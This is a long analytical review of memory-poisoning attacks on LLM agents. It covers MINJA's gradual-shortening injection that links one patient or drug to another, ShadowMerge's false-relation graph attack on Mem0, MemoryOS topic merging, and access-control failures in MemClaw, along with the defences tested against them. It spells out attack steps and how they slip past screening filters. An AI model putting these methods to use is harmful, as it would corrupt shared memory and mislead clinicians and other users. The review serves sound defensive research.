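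Rewriting worked well in the Slack test because the shared memory was all conversation. In EHRAgent, it could correct the stored question without correcting the code stored with it. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest value from the highest, when it should have compared the last value with the first. Rewriting removed the request for only the size from the stored question but kept the code. A later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of the correct answer, −1.

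Many of these errors would be hard to notice. In eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures without the defence and no answer in the other 2%. In the more complex MIMIC-III database, the altered code failed visibly more often, and the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures.

An attacker with an ordinary account could send the same kind of message. A request to count each patient only once has a plausible purpose, so a filter for malicious instructions would be unlikely to reject it. The attacker still has a harder task than Yang and colleagues' honest users, because an attacker usually wants a particular error to reach a particular person. But a defence that checks only whether a message looks hostile misses the harm that a sincere message can do in the wrong context.

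### How separation by identifier can fail

Isolated memories don't have to be in different databases. In Mem0, as Gao and colleagues describe it, all users' records share the same physical storage, and the system separates them with filters. For user u, the retrieval step becomes:

E(q, u, M) = the k records in M belonging to u that are most similar to q

This approach, logical separation, depends on the system labelling each record with the right owner and correctly identifying who is making each request. The filter must also apply on every route to the records, since a single route without it can expose the whole collection.

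Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a study of the simplest failure, in which the agent searched all users' records together and returned some that belonged to another user. In MemLeak's tests with synthetic users, any one of three measures could block the leak: dividing the store, filtering records by owner, or checking each record's owner after the search.

Margalit and colleagues found a less obvious failure in MemClaw, their own service. Each customer organisation, or tenant, can divide its agents into groups, which the service calls fleets. A record may be visible to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. The rule that the service should follow is simple:

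if a reader receives record r, then that reader is entitled to see r

Software can get a record from MemClaw by searching by meaning or by supplying the record's identifier. To test both routes, Margalit and colleagues created four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, and the rules should have blocked 164 of the 192 attempts.

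Requests by identifier returned the secret in all 164 cases. This did not by itself prove a fault, because the test used a key with access to the whole tenant. Margalit and colleagues therefore repeated the request with a key for a single agent allowed to read only within its own fleet. The agent still received a record from another fleet. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the record checked only the tenant.

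The company fixed this on 31 May 2026, a day after the measurements. In a new test, the service refused all 36 requests that agents of this kind made for other fleets' records, and allowed all 36 from agents with permission to read across fleets.

Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (43.9%), even though each search specified the agent's own fleet. It also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 permitted cases. Margalit and colleagues attribute these misses to similarity ranking, but the totals would also fit a search that ignored fleet boundaries and hid private secrets even from their owners. Exactly 72 attempts involved a fleet's secret and an agent from a different fleet, and exactly four involved an agent looking for its own private secret. In a separate experiment, however, agents searched for other fleets' facts 80 times and found none, so the evidence on search is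 mixed.

An attacker who wants to read a victim's records could exploit the fault in requests by identifier, if they can make such requests and know the identifier. To poison the victim's answers, the attacker needs the victim's agent to retrieve the attacker's record. Agents usually find memories by searching, so a faulty search filter is the greater danger for poisoning.

All of these tests took place inside one tenant, so they show that boundaries between groups of agents can fail, but not that one MemClaw customer could reach another's memory. Margalit and colleagues report that the service checks the tenant on every route and expect it to reject cross-tenant requests, but they did not test this. An account holder also can't count on such a fault, because they don't know whether their records reach anyone else unless they can see the access rules or test them from a second account.

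### Taking over the victim's account

When each user's memory is isolated, Dong and colleagues fall back on account hijacking, which they argue is far more feasible than getting the privileged access that earlier attacks assumed. That may be true, but they don't compare hijacking with the attack in their own threat model, which requires only an ordinary account. A hijacker also has to steal a password, take over a logged-in session or get past authentication in some other way.

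An attacker who hijacks the victim's account has much more power over the victim's memory. ChatGPT, for example, lets users review a summary of what it remembers, correct it and delete saved memories. A hijacker could use these tools to inspect at least part of the memory, change it and check the result, none of which they could do to another person's memory from an ordinary account. They could also ask ChatGPT directly to remember a false fact, so they would often not need Dong and colleagues' method of gradually leading an agent to write a malicious record.

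An attacker who hijacks an account with isolated memory can affect only its owner, whereas a record planted in a shared store can affect anyone who asks a similar question. Poisoning the isolated memory could still be useful to the attacker, because a false record may remain after the owner changes the password and regains control.

The defences also differ. Stronger authentication can stop a hijacker, while logs of who wrote each record help against a legitimate user who poisons a shared store. In tests of MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues traced all 50 chains of four linked records back to the right writers. After an account takeover, however, the same kind of log would show the victim as the writer.

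An attacker might also impersonate a user without taking over the account. If a memory service trusted the user identifier in each request, someone who could alter the request might write to another person's store. MemClaw guards against a version of this by discarding any agent identity the sender supplies and using the one attached to their key. Without such a check, an attacker would not need the victim's password but would still be bypassing access control, which Luo and colleagues exclude from ordinary-interaction access. Dong and colleagues measured success rates on agents with shared stores, so their results don't show how often either kind of impersonation would work.

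## Writing to memory when the agent saves its own answers

An account holder chooses the question in a record but not the answer stored with it. Dong and colleagues designed an attack called MINJA (memory injection attack) that uses a series of messages, each a little shorter than the last, to get the agent to write a harmful answer. They released the work in March 2025, presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and revised it in February 2026.

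### Linking an innocent question to a wrong answer

MINJA is designed to make the agent answer later questions about a victim term, v, as if they were about a target term, t. The attacker picks both terms, which could be the ID numbers of two patients. A clinician who requests patient v's prescriptions would then get patient t's.

Let q_v be a question about patient v, and let R_t be the reasoning and code that would answer the same question about patient t. The attacker wants the agent to store q_v with R_t. But q_v doesn't mention t, so a model given only q_v has nothing that would lead it to produce R_t. If the pair were later shown to a model as an example, nothing in it would explain the change of patient either.

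A linking step, b, closes this gap. It is a short false statement, placed at the start of the answer, that gives a reason to treat v as t. For two patients, it might be that the hospital now keeps one patient's data under the other's number. The record that the attacker wants is then:

(q_v, b + R_t)

The position of b matters because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. Once it has stated that the data are under t, looking up t is the logical next step. The linking step also has to be general, because the attacker can't predict whether the victim will ask about weight, cost or medication. So b mentions only the two terms and works for any question about v.

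### Gradually removing the false text

The attacker gets the agent to write b by adding text to the question that asserts the link. Dong and colleagues call this text an indication prompt and divide it into pieces, r₁ to rₙ. If the agent accepts the text, it repeats the link in its answer and then reasons about t. The resulting record is:

(q_v + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, b + R_t)

The answer is now what the attacker wants, but the question is not. Agents retrieve records by comparing questions, and no clinician would add this text to theirs, so a genuine question about v might match other records better. The attacker therefore sends the same question again and again, removing one piece of the added text each time:

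- q_v + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + rₙ
- q_v + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁
- and so on, down to q_v + r₁
- q_v

The last message is an ordinary question, but the agent usually gives the false answer because it searches its memory for similar questions, finds the attacker's earlier versions and imitates the answers stored with them. In MINJA's experiments, the agents retrieved three to five examples for each question. By the last message, memory could hold at least that many earlier versions of the same question, so all the examples in the prompt could come from the attacker.

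Gradual shortening helps, but the attack can work without it. When Dong and colleagues left it out in tests on three pairs of drugs in the hospital dataset eICU, the injection success rate fell from 93.3% to 75.6%. The end-to-end success rate fell much less, from 87.8% to 82.2%.

Shortening also removes the false link only from the question. In the paper's sample records, the stored answer still states the link, and the code looks up the wrong patient or drug. The longer versions of the question also stay in memory, and an account holder can't delete them. Someone who read the whole store could find the attack quite easily, but a retriever that compares only questions ignores the answers.

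### The experiments and their results

Dong and colleagues tested three agents on four datasets. EHRAgent answered questions about hospital records in MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP, a planning agent, shopped in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The third agent, which the researchers built themselves, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

| Dataset | What the attack swaps | False reason that the attacker supplies |
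|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One patient for another | One patient's data are now under the other's number |
| eICU | One drug for another | An error has put one drug's data under the other's name |
| WebShop | One product for another | The requested kind of product is always out of stock |
| MMLU | The correct letter for the one four places later | A word in the question is unsafe, so the agent must encode its answer |

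The MMLU attack is less dangerous than the others. The questions have four options, A to D, so moving the answer four letters forward always gives a letter from E to H. A user would see at once that the answer wasn't one of the options.

For each combination of agent, dataset and model, the researchers chose nine pairs of victim and target terms. For each pair, they randomly mixed 15 attack queries with 50 harmless queries from other users (10 and 30 for MMLU). The harmless queries were unrelated to the victim term. EHRAgent began with four records in memory, and the other two agents with none. After the attack, the researchers sent 30 new questions containing the victim term (10 for MMLU) and counted how many answers contained the attacker's reasoning.

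| Agent and model | Dataset | Injection success rate | End-to-end success rate | Lowest and highest pair, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3–76.7% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7–96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | WebShop | 96.3% | 77.4% | 56.7–96.7% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | WebShop | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.3–100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | 40–100% |
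| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100% | 68.9% | 30–100% |

On average, 98.2% of attack queries produced the intended record, and 76.8% of victim queries got the attacker's reasoning. The first figure, the injection rate, is higher partly because the attacker's last message closely matches their own earlier ones, whereas a victim words the question independently. Success also depended heavily on the pair. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the wide ranges in the table, because when the researchers repeated the test on three pairs, the standard deviation for each pair was below 6 percentage points.

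The attack lowered average performance on other users' unrelated questions by at most 1.5 percentage points in the hospital and shopping tests, but by 10 points on MMLU. Dong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of harmless examples, because it shrank to 4.4 points when the agent retrieved eight records instead of five. Disrupting unrelated answers would make an operator more likely to notice the attack.

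Earlier attacks can make later ones less successful. In one test on each hospital dataset, the researchers planted records for one pair and then attacked another. In MIMIC-III, the second attack's end-to-end success rate was 30%, compared with 50% when nobody had attacked the store before. In eICU, it was 70%, compared with 86.7%.

### How many messages one pair requires

An "attack query" in these results is a whole series of messages. The researchers shortened the added text four times for patients and five times for drugs, products and MMLU terms. Counting the full version, each attack query therefore takes five or six messages:

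messages per pair = attack queries × (number of shortenings + 1)

| Dataset | Calculation | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 15 × (4 + 1) | 75 |
| eICU | 15 × (5 + 1) | 90 |
| WebShop | 15 × (5 + 1) | 90 |
| MMLU | 10 × (5 + 1) | 60 |

The published algorithm's loop starts with the first shortened version, which would make the totals 60, 75, 75 and 50. But the paper's step-by-step results list five steps for MIMIC-III and six for eICU and WebShop, which fits only if the attacker also sends the full version. Neither count includes retries.

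The attacker sent more messages than all the other users combined. If EHRAgent stored every interaction, its memory at the end of a MIMIC-III test held four initial records, 50 from other users and 75 from the attacker, so 58% of the records were the attacker's. In the MMLU test, the attacker's share was two-thirds. A busy hospital agent would have far more records from other people, and a limit on messages per account would slow the attack. Dong and colleagues reply that several attackers could share the work, although this requires more than one account.

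An attacker sometimes needs only two malicious messages. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, sent that many in each test, trying 50 versions of the false text on one pair of patients. When memory began empty, the attack succeeded in about 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. It almost always failed when memory already held six genuine records, including two about the victim patient. The number of messages an attacker needs therefore depends on what else is in memory, which they can't see.

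### Who controls the write gate

In MINJA's threat model, the agent uses user feedback to decide which answers to store. This check is meant to keep mistakes out of memory, but the attacker can approve answers that contain the false link and reject the rest, including correct ones, so π(q, a) equals 1 for exactly the answers they want stored.

Being able to approve answers gives the attacker more power than the term "query-only" suggests, because approval is separate from sending queries and reading replies, and it directly affects what the agent stores. An ordinary account may well allow it, since many products ask users to rate answers, but a rating affects memory only if the operator has connected the two.

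Of the three agents, only RAP filters what it stores. Dong and colleagues say that it keeps only correctly executed queries, because a shopper can easily tell whether the agent bought the right thing. Yet in one of their sample records, the user asks for a children's toothbrush and the agent buys dental floss picks. An honest shopper would reject that purchase, as would a program that compared it with the request, so the record can pass as a success only if the attacker's approval counts. RAP's injection rates of 96.3% and 99.3% therefore apply to a filter that relies on the current user's approval, and an independent check could lower them considerably.

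EHRAgent and the question-answering agent store everything, so π(q, a) is always 1. The attacker doesn't have to get records past a filter, but also can't stop the agent from saving failed attempts. If the model ignores the false text and answers correctly, the agent stores a correct answer to a question about v. That record may later compete with the malicious ones and help protect the victim.

The published algorithm stores an answer only if it is the malicious one the attacker wanted. A feedback gate would behave this way if the attacker judged the answers, but this rule contradicts the statement that two of the agents store everything. According to the paper, injection followed the algorithm for every attack query, so it's unclear whether failed attempts on those two agents stayed in memory.

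The contradiction probably had little effect on the reported rates because failures were rare. In the hospital and shopping tests, at least 95.9% of attack queries produced the intended reasoning at every stage of shortening. The contradiction would matter much more with a model on which the false text usually failed. A store that kept everything would then fill up with correct answers about the victim, while one that followed the algorithm would contain only the attacker's few successes.

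### Gates that the attacker doesn't control

An operator could check answers independently before saving them, instead of asking the user. If the correct answer is known, this check can reject a record that answers a question about one patient with another patient's prescriptions. Xiong and colleagues got their best results for EHRAgent with this kind of check, but a hospital rarely knows the correct answers in advance, since its staff use the agent to find them.

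Checking the answer may not be enough, because a record can contain a correct answer and a false statement about something else. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, exploited this in a system where three agents debate each question and store the discussion only if they solve the task. One of the agents is malicious. It helps the others reach the right answer but adds a false claim that applies only to a particular later task. The claim doesn't affect the current answer, so the system still stores the discussion.

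With the model gpt-5.4-nano, the system stored at least one false claim within three attempts in 94.7–100% of cases. Even when the malicious agent took no part in the later task, the stored claim could lead the other agents to the chosen wrong answer. In the simpler of two memory designs, this happened in 22.9–60.2% of the tasks they would otherwise have got right, depending on the benchmark. In the other design, which organises past experience more selectively, the range was 9.9–18.4%.

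This attacker is a member of the team and writes part of the stored answer, which an account holder can't do. They also know the later task in advance. But an account holder could add a false claim to a question that the agent then answers correctly. If the agent stores the whole question, a gate that checks only the answer would let the claim through. Ahn and Chang did not test this route, so their success rates don't apply to it.

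A language model can also screen records before they enter memory. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on a model's assessment and on checks for unsafe code, wrong answers and known attack phrases, and saved only records with high scores. They tested this with 101 malicious queries to a hospital-records agent, using the same model to run the agent and to assess candidate records.

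With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 records that reached it, so nothing malicious or useful got in. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because malicious and harmless records had the same score. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a model's approval kept many accidental errors out of memory, but an attacker can word a false claim to convince the model.

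### Tests on newer models

MINJA's main experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on MMLU. They reported an injection rate of 100% and an end-to-end rate of over 90%. They left out Llama-2-7B because it scored below 20% on the two sets of questions they checked, which is worse than guessing.

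Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, a paper that proposes a defence, ran MINJA on MMLU with four models. The injection success rate varied enormously:

| Model | Injection success rate without a defence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, is the newest and most capable of the four but also the easiest to attack, so newer models aren't automatically safer. The attack failed almost completely on Qwen3-8B. That model still answered about 82% of the questions correctly during the attack, so the failure wasn't simply because it was too weak to test. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

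These tests don't show how often the attack on DeepSeek-V4 succeeded end to end. Liu and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for the whole task, but it counts every wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, that rate was 17.7%, although only 3.1% of attack queries produced a malicious record.

MINJA did much worse on some other tasks. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own attack in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, counting an attack as successful when the agent failed a task it had completed with clean memory. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require tools, MINJA's success rate was 13.6% with GPT-4o and 27.8% with Llama-3.1-70B. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, it was 60.0% with GPT-4o and 43.3% with Llama-3.1-70B.

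Even the 13.6% overstates the harm in the GPT-4o test on AgentDojo. Zou and colleagues found no clear difference in the agent's average performance between attacked and clean memory. The attack made the agent fail some tasks, but the agent did better on others. On τ³-bench, GPT-4o's average performance did get worse after the attack.

Zou and colleagues adapted MINJA to six kinds of memory, including summaries, user profiles and graphs. The attack relies on an agent that stores whole questions with its own answers and later imitates them, so it loses much of its advantage when memory keeps only a summary. The model can't be the main reason for the gap between these results and MINJA's original ones, because both include GPT-4o.

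### Screening the attacker's messages

Every message in a series except the last contains false text, so a defender has several chances to catch the attack. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen queries under two sets of instructions. The tailored set told it to look for claims that one thing's data were stored under another's name, while the general set told it to flag anything that might carry a risk.

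| Agent and dataset | Attack queries caught, tailored | Attack queries caught, general | Harmless queries wrongly flagged, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, WebShop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored detector caught nearly every attack on EHRAgent and none on the other two agents, where the attacker used a different story. An operator could write a new detector for each agent, but an attacker could also invent a new story. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the tailored detector, so it's hard to judge how practical the detector would be even for EHRAgent.

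The general detector would be unusable on MIMIC-III, where it flagged 68% of harmless queries. On eICU, it caught 90% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that screening has a fundamental limitation, but their eICU result is much better than that suggests.

The table also treats each attack query separately, whereas an operator can look at everything an account sends. On WebShop, the general detector caught 39% of attack queries. If each of the 15 queries for a pair had an independent 39% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be:

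1 − (1 − 0.39)¹⁵ ≈ 0.999

The true figure is probably lower because the 15 queries contain similar false text, and a detector that misses one may miss them all. Still, a detector too weak to block every message may be good enough to identify the account. At the 4% false-alarm rate on MMLU, an honest user who asked ten harmless questions would also have about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one alarm, so a single flag would be a poor reason to suspend an account.

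Liu and colleagues tested a similar monitor, in which a language model reads a user's requests as they accumulate and looks for harmful intent that no single message reveals. On MMLU with DeepSeek-V4, the monitor cut MINJA's injection rate from 91.8% to 1.4%. Using a language model to check each retrieved record instead cut the rate to 3.0%. Checking records at retrieval can prevent new injections because MINJA's shortened messages depend on the agent seeing the earlier malicious answers.

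Simpler filters barely helped. A small safety classifier left DeepSeek-V4's injection rate at 83.8%, and a filter that looks for statistically unusual text left it at 87.8%. MINJA's messages are fluent and contain no requests that a general safety filter would flag as dangerous.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a filter can't pick out malicious records by their embeddings, because malicious and harmless records overlap when plotted. Liu and colleagues' proposed defence casts doubt on this. It uses a small detector trained on a language model's internal representations of the user's question and the retrieved record. The two kinds of record overlapped in the raw representations too, but the detector separated them well enough to cut the injection rate to 0.3% with DeepSeek-V4 and 10.4% with GPT-4o-mini.

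MMLU is an easy test for such defences because models can answer most of its questions without any examples, so a filter could discard many harmless records with little visible effect on accuracy. EHRAgent depends more on its memory, and its users' questions about patient records caused most of the false alarms in MINJA's screening tests. Liu and colleagues did not test MINJA or their defences against it on a hospital agent.

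## Writing to memory when the system extracts or merges facts

Many memory systems process a message heavily before storing anything, unlike the agents MINJA was designed for. A model may pick out facts, reword them, merge them with older ones, assign them to a topic or discard them. An account holder controls the input to these steps but can't see the output.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calls a write "direct" when an explicit command to save something determines the content, and "inferred" when the model's own reasoning does. In an inferred write, the attacker can only supply material and hope the model draws the intended conclusion.

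### How Mem0 turns a conversation into facts

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a system with two such steps. In the extraction step, a language model reads the latest exchange between user and assistant, along with the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation:

candidate facts = Extract(summary, ten earlier messages, latest exchange)

In the update step, the system finds the ten stored memories most similar to each candidate fact. The model compares them and chooses one of four operations:

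- add the fact as a new memory
- update an existing memory with extra detail
- delete an existing memory that the fact contradicts
- do nothing

*ER-MIA* (2026), which describes attacks on Mem0 and a similar system, treats extraction and updating as separate points of attack. Extraction can turn malicious text into a candidate memory, and the update step can store a harmful record or delete a correct one. Deletion is particularly useful to an attacker with an ordinary account, who can't delete other people's records directly. In a shared store, they might only have to contradict a true record for the system to remove it.

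Mem0 has since changed this design. According to its migration guide, the newer release makes a single call to the model, which can only add memories. When information changes, the system keeps the old fact alongside the new one and relies on search to rank the better one higher. An attacker can no longer get a true fact deleted in this way, but a false fact also stays in memory after an honest user corrects it.

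### Extraction changes the wording but can keep the meaning

Rewriting can block an attack by accident. When Gowda ran the AgentPoison attack against Mem0, the attack's retrieval success rate was zero. AgentPoison depends on precisely optimised wording, which Mem0's language model removed when it rewrote the text. Stores that kept the original text remained fully exposed. Mem0 was also much slower, taking about three seconds to process each entry, compared with less than a millisecond for a plain store.

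An attack that depends on meaning has a better chance. *MemPoison* (2026) designs false records to survive processing by making the trigger and the harmful content read as one coherent memory. After such records were planted, the attack's success rate stayed high through 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, whether the system consolidated, updated or forgot its memories. Consolidation hurt ordinary performance more, cutting accuracy from 93% to 81%, because the summarising model merged related details and sometimes invented new ones.

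Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. In PASB, a study by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in another. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agent relied on it less after the researchers edited the notes. An attacker might therefore make a cautious statement that looks harmless, and the system might leave out the caution when it summarizes the statement.

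An attacker who can't watch the target system can still test malicious text elsewhere. In *MemoryDojo*, a language model receives a description of a memory system and repeatedly revises the text, using trial runs in a separate environment to see which versions survive. The target system may process the final version differently.

### MemoryOS sorts interactions by topic

*Memory OS of AI Agent* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes MemoryOS, a memory system for assistants that hold long conversations. It saves each interaction as a "page" containing the user's message, the assistant's reply and the time. A language model decides whether the page continues the previous discussion, and it also summarises the linked pages.

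New pages join a short-term queue that holds seven. Once the queue is full, each new page pushes the oldest into mid-term memory. An attacker who sends a single message has to wait for later interactions to push it into mid-term memory, or send more messages to speed this up.

Mid-term memory groups pages on the same topic into segments. The system compares a page p with a segment s using two measures of similarity:

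score(p, s) = cos(e_p, e_s) + |K_p ∩ K_s| / |K_p ∪ K_s|

Here e_p and e_s are the embeddings of the page and the segment, and K_p and K_s are their keywords, which a language model chooses. The second term, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of keywords the page and segment share divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two sets combined. The page joins the segment if the score is above 0.6.

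Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.45, and the page has three keywords and the segment has four, with two in common. There are five distinct keywords in total, so the score is 0.45 + 2/5 = 0.85, and the page joins the segment. With no keywords in common, the score would be 0.45, and the page wouldn't join.

The attacker's message influences both terms, but the attacker doesn't see the existing segments or the keywords the model chooses. *InjecMEM*, which attacks MemoryOS, uses a weighted version of this formula and assumes that the embedding, keyword and summary models are hidden from the attacker.

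MemoryOS then decides which topics deserve a place in long-term memory by calculating each segment's "heat":

heat = times retrieved + number of pages + e^(−Δt/μ)

Δt is the number of seconds since the system last retrieved the segment, and μ is 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The last term is close to 1 for a recently retrieved segment and slowly falls towards 0 as Δt grows. When the heat exceeds 5, a language model uses the segment to update the long-term profiles of the user and the assistant. When mid-term memory is full, the system removes the segments with the lowest heat.

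A four-page segment that the system has just retrieved for the first time has a heat of about 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which is enough. An attacker could reach this by sending a few messages on one topic and then asking about it.

The lists of facts in long-term memory hold 100 entries each, and new entries push out the oldest. An attacker who sends enough messages might displace genuine facts as well as add false ones. But MemoryOS builds a profile of one user, so this affects no one else unless an operator lets several people share the memory.

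### How a sentence becomes part of a graph

Chhikara and colleagues also built a version of Mem0 with graph memory. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital's assistant that the main pharmacy closes at ten. A language model first identifies the entities, here the pharmacy and the time. It then connects them with a labelled relation:

(main pharmacy, closes at, 10 p.m.)

Next, the system compares the embedding of each entity with those already in the graph. If it finds a close enough match, such as "hospital pharmacy", it attaches the relation to that entity. Otherwise it creates a new entity. It also looks for older relations that conflict with the new one. A language model decides whether any of these are out of date, and the system marks those that are as invalid but keeps them as history.

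When someone later asks about the pharmacy, the system finds the matching entity and explores the relations around it. It also compares the whole question with the text of every relation in the graph.

A false sentence can fail at any of these steps. The model may not extract a relation from it, or the system may attach the relation to a different pharmacy. The system may also give the relation a label that has little to do with opening hours, so the relation never competes with the true one. Even a relation with the right pharmacy and a suitable label may rank too low for the agent to see it.

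### How ShadowMerge makes a false relation compete with a true one

Luo and colleagues designed ShadowMerge, which they published in May 2026, to get past all of these steps with one ordinary message. Let the true relation be (a, r, v), where a is the entity, r the type of relation and v its value. The attacker wants the system to store:

(a, r′, v′), where the system treats r′ as equivalent to r, but v′ contradicts v

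Luo and colleagues give an example from medical research. A user asks whether nitric oxide is crucial for certain effects of the drug rosiglitazone. The correct answer is yes, but the attacker wants the agent to answer no. If the system stores the false relation that nitric oxide isn't crucial, its memory contains both that relation and the true one. A later question about nitric oxide can retrieve both, and the model has to choose between them.

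Before sending the message, the attacker picks an entity that the victim's question is likely to mention, which Luo and colleagues call the anchor. They then choose a false relation that the system is likely to treat as the same type as the true one. Finally, they write a natural remark from which the system should extract the false relation.

The attacker can't see the real graph, so they make these choices with public data and substitutes for the hidden components. Luo and colleagues express what the attacker tries to maximise as a product:

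Pr(the system stores and merges the relation) × Pr(the system retrieves it, given that it was merged)

These probabilities are likely to be lower the less the substitutes resemble the real system. The product leaves out the final answer because the attacker has more control over the earlier steps.

### Tests on medicine, shopping and tool use

Luo and colleagues tested three assistants, each with its own version of Mem0's graph memory. One answered medical research questions from PubMedQA, and another recommended products from WebShop. The third used simulated tools from ToolEmu, in situations where a mistake could move money, expose medical records or unlock a door. GPT-5.5 ran the agents and extracted the relations.

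The researchers ran 113 poisoning experiments, each on a different anchor. In each experiment, they stored 20 unrelated interactions, one true statement involving the anchor and then the attacker's message. They then asked five questions related to the anchor and ten unrelated ones. They compared ShadowMerge with a plain false claim and with adapted versions of MINJA and GRAGPoison, which attacks graphs that a system builds from documents.

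| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The comparison with MINJA isn't entirely fair. Luo and colleagues reduced MINJA to a single message to match ShadowMerge, and this removed MINJA's gradual shortening. The low scores show that the reduced version transfers poorly to graphs, but the full attack might fail less often.

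ShadowMerge rarely failed at any step. On average, the system stored the false relation and attached it to the right part of the graph in 95.8% of cases, and retrieved it in 94.8%. When retrieved, the false relation was the first item of evidence 91.6% of the time. Once it was in the prompt, the agent gave the attacker's answer about 99% of the time (the end-to-end rate divided by the retrieval rate). Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 98.4% without an attack to 97.3%.

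Several features of the test favoured the attacker. The memory was small, and only one earlier interaction was certain to support the truth about the anchor, whereas a busy system might hold many such interactions. The agents could retrieve only graph relations and had no separate text memory that might have contradicted them. They were also instructed to use relevant evidence from the graph, which may partly explain why they relied on it so readily.

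More background interactions made little difference. In a smaller test with 30 of the anchors, the success rate was 91.3% with 20 background interactions, 97.3% with 30 and 90.0% with 40. But these interactions were about other subjects, so the test doesn't show what would happen if many users had confirmed the true relation.

It's also unclear what happened to Mem0's check for conflicts. Luo and colleagues argue that graph-memory systems leave such conflicts unresolved, but Chhikara and colleagues describe a model that resolves them. The published success rates for each step track only the false relation, so Mem0 may have missed the conflict or treated the true relation as out of date because the false one arrived later. The second outcome would help the attacker even more, because a system that resolves conflicts by preferring newer information gives an advantage to whoever writes last,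 whether or not they are right.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Luo and colleagues replaced each of the three choices with a simpler version and repeated the attack on the same 30 anchors:

| Version | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92% | 90% | 92% | 91.3% |
| Simpler choice of entity | 80% | 60% | 30% | 56.7% |
| False relation from a template | 62% | 72% | 28% | 54.0% |
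| Simple paraphrase as the message | 72% | 82% | 12% | 55.3% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. The highest success rates did require all three, but each weakened version still succeeded in more than half of cases on average. The careful choices mattered most for ToolEmu, where the success rate fell to 30% or less. They suggest that the choice of entity matters more there because workflows have fewer alternative names or identifiers than products and research papers.

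Changing the models had less effect. The attack succeeded slightly more often when DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini-3.1 Pro answered the victim's questions than when GPT-5.5 did. The success rate dropped most when DeepSeek-V4 Pro extracted the relations, but it was still 86.0%.

The researchers also tried Graphiti, another graph-memory system, on ten of the ToolEmu anchors. Graphiti stored the false relation every time but attached it to the right entity in only 80% of cases. The attack's end-to-end success rate was also 80%, compared with 92% for Mem0 on the same anchors.

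### Rewording is a weak defence against false relations

Luo and colleagues tested one defence, in which a language model paraphrased the attacker's message before the memory system processed it. The attack's average success rate was 91.3% both with and without the defence. With the defence, the rate fell by 10 percentage points on WebShop but rose by 2 on PubMedQA and 8 on ToolEmu.

This is unsurprising, because the model had instructions to preserve the message's meaning and all its important details, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the same entity and false value. Mem0's rewriting stopped AgentPoison because that attack needs exact wording, whereas ShadowMerge depends only on the claim's meaning.

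Luo and colleagues propose checks on the relations themselves, but did not test them. A system could record who wrote each relation, restrict who may change certain facts, and hide unresolved conflicts from other users. A hospital, for example, might let only pharmacists change facts about drug doses, but a shared shopping assistant has no obvious expert to decide which product is best. These measures could also block honest corrections.

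### What the results mean for the current version of Mem0

ShadowMerge needs labelled relations, which Mem0 no longer creates. According to Mem0's *Graph Memory*, the hosted product now links memories that mention the same person, place or concept, but doesn't record how those people, places or concepts are related. The links affect only the order of search results. Mem0 has removed graph memory from its open-source version.

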